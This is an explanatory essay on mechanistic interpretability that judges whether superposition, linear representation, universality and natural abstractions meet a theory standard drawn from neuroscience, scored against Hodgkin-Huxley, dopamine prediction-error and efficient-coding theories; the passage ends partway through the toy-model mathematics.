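# Do superposition, linear representation, universality and natural abstractions meet neuroscience's standard for a theory?

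## The four ideas and the four marks used to judge them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody specifies the steps the trained network uses to compute its output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies trained networks to work out those steps. It began with image classifiers and now deals mostly with language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

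Four ideas recur in the field. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent properties of their inputs as directions in a space of numbers. Superposition means storing more properties than that space has dimensions. Universality is the claim that separately trained networks develop the same internal parts. Natural abstractions are summaries of the world that many kinds of learner should arrive at because of how the world is structured. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the first three as core hypotheses that have shaped researchers' methods but that nobody has yet rigorously proved.

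A lack of data cannot explain why these ideas have not become a theory. Researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), and the remaining difficulty is complexity rather than opacity. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's cells. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists access to every neuron, for as many stimuli as one likes, as the first advantage of interpretability. Yet researchers have few general statements that predict what the next network will contain. More recording may not help much. As Ba noted in *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), brain recordings became larger and finer over the past decade, but a mechanistic theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour remains elusive.

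Neuroscience has a few theories that organized their data, and these share four marks: they are compact, they make quantitative predictions, they passed risky tests, and their mechanisms were later confirmed. Some researchers dispute whether this standard suits artificial networks. It at least comes from a related field, since The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes interpretability's connection to neuroscience as explicit.

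### Neurons, activation vectors and the residual stream

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. Bau Lab's teaching page *Neuron Interpretation* gives an example with three neurons and the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). The first neuron multiplies each input by the matching weight (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01) and adds the results, 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, to get about 0.67. The second neuron's sum is 1.57 and the third's is −3.02. The layer then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so the output is (0.67, 1.57, 0.00).

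A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number. (Below, "nerve cell" and "brain neuron" refer to neurons in the brain.) The whole list of outputs is called an activation vector. Three numbers specify a point in three-dimensional space, and researchers likewise picture a longer list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

Language models use a layered architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running activation vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately and contains the neurons. Both parts take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. For example, if a token's stream is (1.0, 0.0, 2.0), attention adds (0.5, 0.0, −1.0) and the MLP adds (0.0,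 2.0, 0.0), the stream leaves the layer as (1.5, 2.0, 1.0). Apart from a rescaling step, the stream at any depth is the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier parts.

ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, so individual neurons may mean something by themselves. There is no reason to expect this of single numbers in the residual stream, because one could rotate its whole coordinate system and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the network computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore typically uses the word "neuron" only for units like those in the MLP.

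### Features and the tools for finding them

Researchers mostly want to find features, but they do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things called features, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes between a feature as a component inside the model and a feature as a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Below, "feature" has the second meaning. For example, a text's being in French is a feature, and where or how a network stores it is a separate question.

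The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons in an image classifier that came close to this, but also one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to inputs that look unrelated is called polysemantic, a term that doesn't imply any particular cause. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list superposition as one possible cause, along with two others: features might lie along separate directions that happen not to line up with the neurons, or noise during training might spread one feature redundantly over several neurons.

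A direction is a line through activation space. Multiplying the matching entries of the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0.0) and the Bau Lab vector (0.67, 1.57, 0.00), then adding the products, gives a reading of about 1.66. Moving the vector two units along the direction, to (1.87, 3.17, 0.00), raises the reading to about 3.66. A network represents a feature linearly when moving along one direction changes the feature's value in this way.

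A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a chosen feature from activation vectors. To look for French, a researcher collects texts labelled French or not French, records the activation vector for each at some layer, and fits a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, w·h + b, that separates the two groups. The researcher then checks it on new texts. Success means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. The same problem arises with brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorized the object.

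An intervention tests whether a model uses a representation. The researcher changes an activation, for example by deleting a direction, strengthening it, or copying in its value from another input, and observes how the output changes. If strengthening the supposed French direction makes a model continue an English text in French, the direction affects the output, but its normal role can still be unclear. Hu and colleagues note that after researchers disable attention heads (the units that make up a transformer's attention layers), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the disabled heads with the rest of the network's response.

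Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary, often several times larger than the number of dimensions. Its encoder assigns each dictionary direction a coefficient z, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the directions in those proportions to give a reconstruction ĥ of the original vector h. In the standard version, training minimizes

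‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, weighted by a constant λ. A larger λ forces the autoencoder to make do with fewer directions. The directions usually have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink all its coefficients, lengthen the directions to compensate, and lower the penalty without using any fewer of them. Other versions simply keep the k largest coefficients, commonly with k between 32 and 150. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is most active and give it a name. The method assumes from the start that activations are sums of directions, so the mere fact that it returns directions is no evidence that the network works that way.

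### How the four ideas fit together

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions, either all features (the strong form) or only some (the weak form).

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, an error in reading one feature that comes from other active features. For example, if three directions are spaced evenly around a plane, a value of 1 on the first produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the others. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks can tolerate interference when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

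Universality is the claim that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation, such as recognizing a car from windows above wheels. Bereska and Gavves distinguish a strong form, in which the same core features and circuits arise every time, from a weak form, in which networks follow common principles but the parts that implement them can vary.

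The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from the researcher John Wentworth, who uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of a chunk of the world that keeps the information relevant "far away" from it. The hypothesis is that these summaries can be short, that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learners converge on roughly the same ones. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a sled, whose speed an experimenter can hold steady by controlling about a dozen variables out of billions.

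Superposition presupposes linear representation. Elhage and colleagues define it as something a linear representation either exhibits or does not, so the concept does not apply to a feature with no direction. Linear representation does not require superposition, because a layer with enough dimensions could represent every feature linearly with no overlap. Universality adds the claim that different networks share features, and natural abstractions would explain why. Bereska and Gavves offer natural abstractions as one possible explanation and the built-in biases of neural networks as another. Two transformers might agree only because they share an architecture, so their agreement is modest support for a claim about learners in general. Persistent disagreement between networks trained on the same data would count against that claim.

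The definition of "feature" can link the ideas before anyone runs an experiment. Elhage and colleagues' working definition is that a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. "Reliably" implies some universality, and "sufficiently large" implies that smaller networks have too few neurons to dedicate one to each feature. They acknowledge that the definition is slightly circular.

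### Organizing theories, descriptive frameworks and the marks

An organizing theory is a small set of claims that yields specific, checkable predictions across many phenomena. Gregor Mendel's 1866 account of heredity is a familiar example. He proposed that each pea plant carries two copies of a factor for a trait, passes one on at random, and shows the dominant version if it has at least one copy of it. If so, about three quarters of the offspring of self-fertilized hybrids should show the dominant form. Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds, the dominant form, and 1,850 wrinkled ones.

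A descriptive framework is a vocabulary that guides research and organizes findings but does not by itself predict what researchers will find. Linnaeus's classification of living things gave naturalists a way to classify a new beetle, but not to work out how many kinds of beetle lived on the next island. Frameworks can still be very valuable. Olah and colleagues point out that biology grew out of the discovery of cells, which was a qualitative result.

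The first mark, compactness, requires few claims that stay few as new cases arrive. Mendel's fit in a sentence.

Quantitative predictions are numbers, ratios or curves that follow from the claims, which is impossible if the claims are vague. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a testable claim about linear representation has to specify the model, the place inside it, the feature, the set of inputs, and whether the claim is about information being present or being used.

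A test is risky if someone stated the prediction beforehand and the predicted result would be unlikely if the theory were false. Mendel predicted that crossing hybrids with pure wrinkled-seed plants would give half round and half wrinkled seeds, then made crosses of this kind. Checking whether the directions for two unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular is a much less risky test because, as Lee and colleagues note, random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. Olah and colleagues proposed a much riskier test for universality, which is to find an unfamiliar feature in artificial networks, predict that animal brains have it too, and then look for it there. Their candidate was the high-low frequency detector, a neuron that responds to fine detail on one side of its view and coarse detail on the other.

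Confirmation of the mechanism means that an independent method later finds the parts that were inferred from behaviour. Mendel inferred paired factors from counts of peas, and nearly forty years later biologists with microscopes identified chromosomes that pair and separate as his factors must. In networks, the second method must not share the first one's assumptions. A sparse autoencoder assumes linear representation, so it cannot independently confirm it. Reading the weights can sometimes provide independent confirmation. Olah and colleagues identified curve-detecting neurons partly from the images that excited them, then read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights. They also set weights by hand to follow that procedure, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the originals.

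Simon and colleagues have a longer list of requirements for a theory of deep learning, modelled on physics. Like the four marks, it includes simplicity, quantitative statements and experimental checks. It also includes practical usefulness, which is not one of the four marks, so an idea can lead to excellent tools and still score poorly here.

| Mark | Passed | Partly passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
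| Compactness | A few fixed claims cover many phenomena | The core is short, but some cases need extra assumptions | The claims multiply about as fast as the findings |
| Quantitative predictions | Predicted numbers match measurements on the real system | Numbers match only in simplified models, or only for some phenomena | Measurements contradict the predicted numbers |
| Risky tests passed | Predictions stated in advance, and unlikely otherwise, came true | The record is mixed, or rival accounts made much the same prediction | The predictions came out false |
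| Confirmation of the mechanism | An independent method found the inferred parts | An independent method found some of them, or found them only in small systems | Researchers looked with a suitable method and the parts were absent |

The remaining score, "untested", applies when nobody has derived a prediction or nobody has carried out the check. If nobody has put a theory to a risky test, it is untested on that mark, even if many findings fit it in hindsight. Judging compactness takes no experiment, so for that mark "untested" can only mean that nobody has stated the theory precisely enough to count its claims.

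## Three neuroscience theories scored on the four marks

Mendel's case was unusually clean. The theories that organized parts of neuroscience have more mixed records, which are a fairer guide to what to expect from a theory of neural networks. Three of the best known are Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, the theory that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward, and efficient coding, the idea that the senses transmit information with as little waste as possible.

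### Hodgkin and Huxley on the nerve impulse

The inside of a resting nerve cell is electrically negative compared with the outside. When the cell fires, sodium ions flow in and potassium ions flow out, making the voltage across its membrane swing by about 100 millivolts and back within a few milliseconds. This swing, called the action potential, travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon. Physiologists found it hard to study because the voltage controls the flow of ions, which in turn changes the voltage.

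The voltage clamp breaks this loop. An experimenter threads a wire into the axon and connects it to an amplifier that supplies just enough current to hold the voltage at a chosen value. The amplifier's current then equals the current crossing the membrane. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the squid's giant axon, which is about half a millimetre wide. They isolated the potassium current by replacing the sodium outside the axon with choline, which cannot cross the membrane (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025, *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*). They then subtracted the potassium current from the total to get the sodium current.

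Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, put the results into one main equation for the current through a patch of membrane:

I = C_M dV/dt + ḡ_K n⁴(V − V_K) + ḡ_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + ḡ_l(V − V_l)

Here V is the voltage measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which behaves as a capacitor. Each of the others is a conductance (how easily one kind of ion crosses) multiplied by the distance between the voltage and the value at which that ion has no net tendency to flow. The last term covers a small leak. The constants ḡ_K and ḡ_Na are maximum conductances, and n, m and h vary between 0 and 1. Each of these three variables follows an equation of the same form, for example

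dn/dt = α_n(1 − n) − β_n n

where the rates α_n and β_n depend only on the voltage.

The powers come from the shape of the recordings. Potassium conductance rises after a delay when the experimenter steps the voltage up, but begins to fall at once when the voltage steps back. This would happen if potassium could cross only while four independent particles were all in position, because all four must arrive before it can cross but only one has to leave to stop it. If n is the chance that one particle is in position, n⁴ is the chance that all four are. In one axon, n was 0.315 at rest and 0.961 at the largest voltage step, so n roughly tripled while n⁴, and with it the conductance, grew about 87-fold. For sodium, the model has three activating particles (m³) and one inactivating particle (h), which shuts off the flow even while the voltage stays up.

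Up to this point, Hodgkin and Huxley were fitting curves. They worked out the rates from voltage-clamp recordings at a series of fixed voltages and fitted simple formulas to the results. They admitted that a fifth or sixth power might have described the potassium conductance better than a fourth, but thought the improvement wasn't worth the added complication. The finished model has about twenty constants.

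The predictions came when they removed the clamp on paper and calculated what the voltage would do if nothing held it. The speed of a travelling impulse is the best example. They guessed a value for a constant K, which depends on the speed, and worked through the equations in small time steps. After a wrong guess the calculated voltage ran off towards plus or minus infinity. Only the correct value brought it back to rest, and that value was 10,470 per second. They combined it with measurements from one particular fibre: its radius a (0.0238 cm), the resistivity R₂ of its interior (35.4 ohm-cm) and its capacitance C_M (a millionth of a farad per square centimetre). The speed is then

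θ = √(Ka / 2R₂C_M) = √(10,470 × 0.0238 / (2 × 35.4 × 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 1,880 cm/s

or 18.8 metres per second. The impulse in that fibre actually travelled at 21.2 metres per second, so the calculation was about 11% too low.

The same equations gave a threshold for firing of about 6 millivolts, against about 8 in the experiments. The calculated peak conductances ranged from 31 to 53 millimhos per square centimetre, and Cole and Curtis had measured 40 in 1939. The equations also reproduced the way an axon can fire when the experimenter switches off a current that had been pushing it away from its threshold. But the calculated exchange of potassium during an impulse was too large, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for the discrepancy.

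Physiologists already knew what an action potential looked like, so most of these were not strictly forecasts. But Hodgkin and Huxley took the constants entirely from the clamp recordings and made no adjustments to fit the impulse. They could hardly have done so, because they usually couldn't tell in advance how changing one equation would alter the final solution.

### What physiologists later found in the membrane

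Hodgkin and Huxley thought that very different equations would probably have matched the experiments as well, and that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively imagined. They had reason for caution, because voltage-clamp recordings had already contradicted their first idea, that a negatively charged carrier moved sodium across the membrane. Such a carrier would have produced a large outward current before the inward one, and the recordings showed no sign of it.

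Hodgkin and Huxley did commit to one physical claim. Conductance depended so steeply on voltage that something in the membrane with a large charge, or a large separation of charge, had to move. That movement would be a small current, which they looked for and did not find. They concluded that it could hardly be more than a few percent of the maximum sodium current.

Twenty-one years later, *Currents Related to Movement of the Gating Particles of the Sodium Channels* (Armstrong and Bezanilla, 1973) reported finding the predicted current in squid axons. *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating* (Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini, 2023) describes how Armstrong and Bezanilla blocked the sodium current with a toxin and replaced the sodium with ions that could not pass. They then alternated positive and negative voltage steps so that the ordinary charging current cancelled out. This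 left a brief current, about 2% of the maximum sodium current, that was nearly over before any significant sodium current would have begun. This was the riskiest of the theory's successful predictions, because Hodgkin and Huxley had published both the current's cause and a limit on its size before anyone could detect it.

In 1952 nobody knew what the ions passed through. Hodgkin and Huxley never wrote about ion channels, and at the 1966 meeting of the Biophysical Society the chair of one session began by forbidding the word "channel". *Single-channel currents recorded from membrane of denervated frog muscle fibres* (Neher and Sakmann, 1976) reported the current through a tiny patch of membrane confined under a glass pipette. The current jumped between fixed levels, as expected if single pores open and close. These pores open in response to a chemical messenger, so the experiment showed that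 channels exist but not that Hodgkin and Huxley's two conductances used them.

In 1998 Doyle, MacKinnon and colleagues published the crystal structure of a bacterial potassium channel, which has four identical subunits around a central pore. That channel has no voltage sensor either. The direct evidence about the charged particles came from voltage-controlled channels, after biologists cloned the gene for one sodium channel in 1984. The protein has four similar domains, each containing a segment with four to seven positive charges. Stühmer and colleagues replaced some of these charges with neutral or negative ones and found that the channel became less sensitive to voltage (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022, *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*).

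A typical voltage-controlled potassium channel has four subunits, which matches n⁴. In the sodium channel, three of the four domains mainly control opening, which matches m³. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini call these numbers a remarkable prediction. The match was partly luck, because Hodgkin and Huxley chose an exponent of four over five or six for potassium partly for convenience. They also underestimated the charge that moves when a sodium channel opens, putting it at six elementary charges. Later measurements for sodium and potassium channels gave 12 to 16.

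Other details were wrong. If the three activating particles moved independently, the gating current should take three times as long as the sodium current to fade after the voltage steps back. In the experiments that Catacuzzeno and colleagues review, it rarely took more than 1.2 times as long.

The most serious correction concerns inactivation. In the 1952 equations, h responds to voltage independently of m. Bezanilla and Armstrong (1977) tested this in *Inactivation of the sodium channel. I. Sodium current experiments* by comparing sodium currents before and after treatment with pronase, an enzyme that destroys inactivation and leaves the rest of the current in place. They found that inactivation starts several hundred microseconds late and concluded that channels have to open before they can inactivate. In their model, the inactivation step does not depend on voltage, and only appears to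 because it follows a step that does. The claim that channels must open first also needed qualifying, because sodium channels can inactivate without opening when the change in voltage is small and lasts long enough, as *Conformations of voltage-sensing domain III differentially define NaV channel closed- and open-state* notes.

Armstrong and Bezanilla also proposed that part of the protein swings into the open pore and plugs it, like a ball on a chain. This became the textbook account. Detailed structures of the channel later showed the supposed ball docked beside the pore instead of inside it. *A mechanistic reinterpretation of fast inactivation in voltage-gated Na+ channels* (Liu, Bassetto and colleagues, 2023) traced the gate to two water-repelling rings at the inner end of the pore. Bezanilla co-wrote that paper and *Molecular Basis of Sodium Channel Inactivation* (Bezanilla, Liu and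 colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "lock and key" model to replace the ball and chain.

Modellers still use the 1952 equations, although the faults can matter in practice. *Phenomenological models of NaV1.5*, a paper on the heart's sodium channel, reports that the equations cannot be tuned to match both how many channels are inactivated at a steady voltage and how quickly they recover, because one parameter sets both.

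### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

Certain nerve cells in the midbrain release dopamine across large parts of the brain. The reward prediction error theory is the claim that brief changes in their firing report how much better or worse things have just turned out than the animal expected, and that the brain uses this report to learn. The mathematics came from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. At each moment t, the temporal-difference error is

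δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward just received, V(s_t) is the total future reward the learner expected from its situation a moment ago, and V(s_{t+1}) is what it expects from its new situation. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. After each step the learner changes its old estimate V(s_t) by a fraction of the error.

Suppose a lamp comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 follows a second later. The animal is partway through training and values the lamp at 0.6. It corrects its estimates by a fifth of each error, and γ is 1. When the lamp comes on, there is no juice yet but the animal's expected reward rises from 0 to 0.6, so the error is 0 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The lamp's value rises by a fifth of that, to 0.68. After many more trials it approaches 1, and then the lamp produces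 an error of 1 and the juice an error of 0. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) pointed out that dopamine cells in monkeys behave this way. The cells fire a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a cue predicts the juice, the cells fire at the cue and hardly respond to the juice. If no juice comes, they fall briefly silent at the time it was due. Schultz's laboratory had already reported much of this pattern, so the paper mainly explained old data.

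Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz then tested a prediction of the theory on monkeys in *Dopamine Responses Comply with Basic Assumptions of Formal Learning Theory* (2001), using a procedure called blocking. An animal first learns that cue A predicts juice. The experimenter then shows A together with a new cue, X, and gives the same juice. The theory implies that the animal should learn nothing about X, because A already predicts the juice and the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If learning depended only on how often a cue and a reward occur together, the animal should learn about X. For comparison, the experimenters paired another new cue, Y, with a cue that had never predicted juice, and gave juice after Y as often as after X. When the monkeys later saw X and Y separately, their dopamine cells responded mostly to Y, and the monkeys licked mostly in response to Y.

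*Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal* (Bayer and Glimcher, 2005) compared the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys with the latest reward minus a weighted average of earlier ones. The two matched well when the reward was above that average, but when it was below, the firing rate barely tracked the size of the shortfall. Dopamine cells fire only a few times a second at rest, so they have little room to signal a shortfall by firing less. The length of the pauses in firing may carry some of the missing information.

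Recordings cannot show that the brain learns from the signal. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this using optogenetics, which involves genetically modifying chosen cells so that pulses of light make them fire. Rats learned that a sound predicted sugar water, then received the same reward after the sound and a visual cue were presented together. Normally the sound would block learning about the visual cue. When the experimenters made dopamine cells fire as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the visual cue, and later went to the reward port when it appeared alone. Pulses given at other times did not have this effect.

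The pulses might instead have led the rats to learn by acting as an extra reward, since rats will work to have their dopamine cells stimulated. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) addressed a related ambiguity by suppressing the burst that dopamine cells fire at a cue. After a cue comes to predict food, animals normally also learn to value a second cue that precedes the first. With the burst suppressed, rats failed to do this, but the first cue could still block learning about others. The rats therefore still had the prediction but had lost the error signal that would have taught them about the second cue.

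Temporal-difference learning also predicts a gradual shift that experimenters failed to see for years. If an animal divides the wait between cue and reward into many short steps, value should spread back from the reward one step at a time, and the dopamine burst should move gradually from the reward towards the cue. In earlier recordings, the burst at the reward seemed to shrink while the burst at the cue grew. Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022) took measurements throughout learning and found the gradual shift in mice.

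*Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (2022), published the same year by Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, is the most serious challenge to the theory so far. They proposed that an animal learns mainly by looking backwards. When something important happens, the animal works out which events reliably came before it, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth finding. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. Temporal-difference models imply that the dopamine response to each drop should stay level or shrink as the mice get used to the setting. The response grew with experience, as the backward-looking account implies.

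Qian, Burrell and colleagues replied in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals During Associative Learning* (2025). They trained mice to expect water after an odour, then gave extra water between trials. The mice licked less at the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second odour announced the extra water, licking and the dopamine response to the first odour fell much less. A backward-looking learner should have treated the two cases alike, because the first odour preceded the same share of the rewards in both. A temporal-difference model fitted the results if it suitably represented the wait between trials.

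That proviso is a weakness. The equation for δ contains a situation s but no rule for how an animal divides the world into situations, so a theorist can often rescue the theory by choosing a different division. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Jeong, found that mice whose rewards came ten times further apart needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so the amount learned per hour was roughly constant. Any account now has to explain this result, and the standard equation, with its fixed correction per trial, does not give this proportion.

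The theory also covers only some dopamine cells. Those that project to the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, respond strongly to new or threatening things and seem to help animals learn to avoid them. Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015) traced part of the subtraction that produces the error to neighbouring inhibitory cells. When they excited these cells in mice, dopamine cells responded to an unexpected reward as though the mouse had partly expected it.

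### Efficient coding

Horace Barlow proposed in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961) that the early stages of the senses recode their input to remove redundancy. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so encoding each point separately would repeat much of the same information. Unlike the other two theories, this one concerns the purpose of a nerve cell's code. Predicting a cell's response requires measuring the animal's surroundings and working out the most efficient code for them.

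Simon Laughlin did this for the fly in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (1981). Consider a cell with a limited range of responses and the same amount of noise at every level. It carries the most information if it uses all its levels equally often. For that, its response to a contrast c must equal the share of contrasts in the environment that are lower than c:

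r(c) / r_max = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all contrasts x below c

where p(x) is how common each contrast is. If 80% of contrasts are below c, the cell should respond at 80% of its maximum. The curve should be steep where contrasts are common, so that the cell separates them well, and nearly flat where they are rare. Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes such as woodland, added them up to get the curve, and recorded from cells one step behind the light receptors in a blowfly's eye. The responses lay close to the curve. Once he had measured the scenes, he had no constant left to adjust.

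Atick and Redlich extended the argument to the retina, most fully in *What Does the Retina Know about Natural Scenes?* (1992). In natural images, power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, so detail ten times as fine has about a hundredth of the power. A filter whose gain rises in proportion to frequency evens out the power, because multiplying the gain by ten multiplies the power by a hundred. But noise is about equally strong at all frequencies, so above some frequency the image is weaker than the noise, and the filter should cut off there.

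In bright light, this gives a cell that compares a small spot with its surroundings, as many cells in the retina do. In dim light, noise obscures fine detail, so the best cell pools light over a wider area. Atick and Redlich's curves agreed with measurements of how well people see fine and coarse patterns at different light levels. But physiologists had known about the spot-and-surround arrangement since the 1950s, so the theory accounted for a known fact, as with the action potential.

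Olshausen and Field moved on to the visual cortex in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996). They trained a program to rebuild small patches of natural photographs by adding up a few patterns φᵢ in amounts aᵢ. It minimized

Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

where the first sum, over the pixels of the image I, is the reconstruction error, and S penalizes the use of many patterns at once. The sparse autoencoders of interpretability have an objective of the same form. Most of the patterns that the program learned were small, striped patches with a definite position, orientation and width. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to patterns of this kind, and nobody had built the stripes into the program.

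The result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) got similar stripes from a method that looks for statistically independent components. Ringach (2002) found that many simple cells in macaque monkeys had blobbier, less elongated receptive fields than the patterns the program learned.

Tests of sparseness itself have had mixed results. Vinje and Gallant (2000) found that cells in the visual cortex of awake macaques fired more selectively when the monkeys saw more of a natural scene around the part that drove each cell. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) reasoned that if the cortex were adapting to a sparse code, its activity should become sparser with experience. They compared ferrets of different ages and found that activity was less sparse in the older animals.

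The boldest successful prediction was about the retina. Some of its output cells respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer, and each type covers the visual field in its own grid. Roy, Jun and colleagues (2021) calculated that two such grids carry the most information when the centres of one are offset from the centres of the other. They then mapped the grids in rats and primates and found this offset between types that signal the same kind of feature, but no relation between the grids of types that signal different features.

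Efficient coding fits whole populations of cells worse. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) recorded from many cells at once in the salamander retina and estimated that the population carried its visual information about ten times over. Some repetition helps when cells are noisy, so an efficient code need not remove all of it, but Barlow's original argument gave no reason to expect this much. The difficulty is greater in the primary visual cortex, which has far more cells than the optic nerve has fibres and so has no obvious need to compress. Barlow concluded in *Redundancy Reduction Revisited* (2001) that he had overemphasized compression, although he still thought brains exploit redundancy in other ways.

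The theory is weakest on how nerve cells achieve the economical code. In the retina, the obvious candidate was the comparison between spot and surround. Pitkow and Meister (2012) tested it on salamander retinas and found that the output was less redundant than the image, but most of the reduction came from the cells' high threshold for firing and only a minority from the surround. For the cortex, sparse coding suggests that cells with similar preferences should suppress one another. Chettih and Harvey (2019) stimulated single cells in the visual cortex of mice and found suppression of roughly this kind. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't single out sparse coding, because many accounts of the cortex include competition between similar cells.

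### How the three theories score

| Mark | Hodgkin–Huxley | Reward prediction error | Efficient coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Passed | Partly passed | Partly passed |
| Quantitative predictions | Passed | Partly passed | Partly passed |
| Risky tests passed | Passed | Passed | Partly passed |
| Confirmation of the mechanism | Passed | Partly passed | Partly passed, barely |

Hodgkin and Huxley's top score on mechanism is debatable, since no independent inactivating particle exists. But they explicitly declined to defend that particle, and the moving charge they did defend was later found where they predicted. Their compactness score is also debatable. The equation covers many phenomena in one axon with one set of constants, but for other kinds of cell, modellers have to measure new constants and often additional currents.

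Reward prediction error scores lower because researchers can choose the situations after the fact and because it fits disappointments poorly. Its mechanism is not confirmed, since part of the calculation remains untraced and Jeong's group disputes what the signal means. It passes on risky tests because the results on blocking and the gradual shift could easily have gone against it, though a reader persuaded by Jeong's experiments would call that record mixed.

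Efficient coding can be stated in one sentence, but to apply it researchers must decide what information the cell has to preserve, how noisy the cell is and how much energy its activity uses. The theory gets a partial score on mechanism because researchers found the efficient output and some of the parts that produce it. In the retina, the part they expected to contribute most to that efficiency contributed less than half.

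Neuroscientists use all three theories without requiring a clean pass on all four marks, so we can't require one of superposition or universality. The gating current took twenty-one years to find, and Steinberg's intervention came sixteen years after the 1997 paper on dopamine. Elhage and colleagues published their account of superposition only in 2022, so the lack of a confirmed mechanism is a mild criticism. The lack of numerical predictions is harder to excuse, because Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the speed of the impulse in the same paper that introduced their equations, and Laughlin needed only light measurements from natural scenes and a few recordings from the fly's eye.

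## Superposition: toy models and the mathematics of storing features

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can compare their number with the width of a layer. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. Most of the later mathematics of superposition starts from their toy model or a close variant.

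### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a shorter activation vector h of m numbers, then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight matrix W is the direction of feature i, and h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The second line takes a reading along every direction, adds a constant from the list b, and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

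L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over many inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The set-up assumes that features are rarely active, that there are more of them than dimensions, and that some matter more than others.

The ReLU in the second line makes superposition worthwhile. Without it, and with a slightly different distribution of inputs, the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

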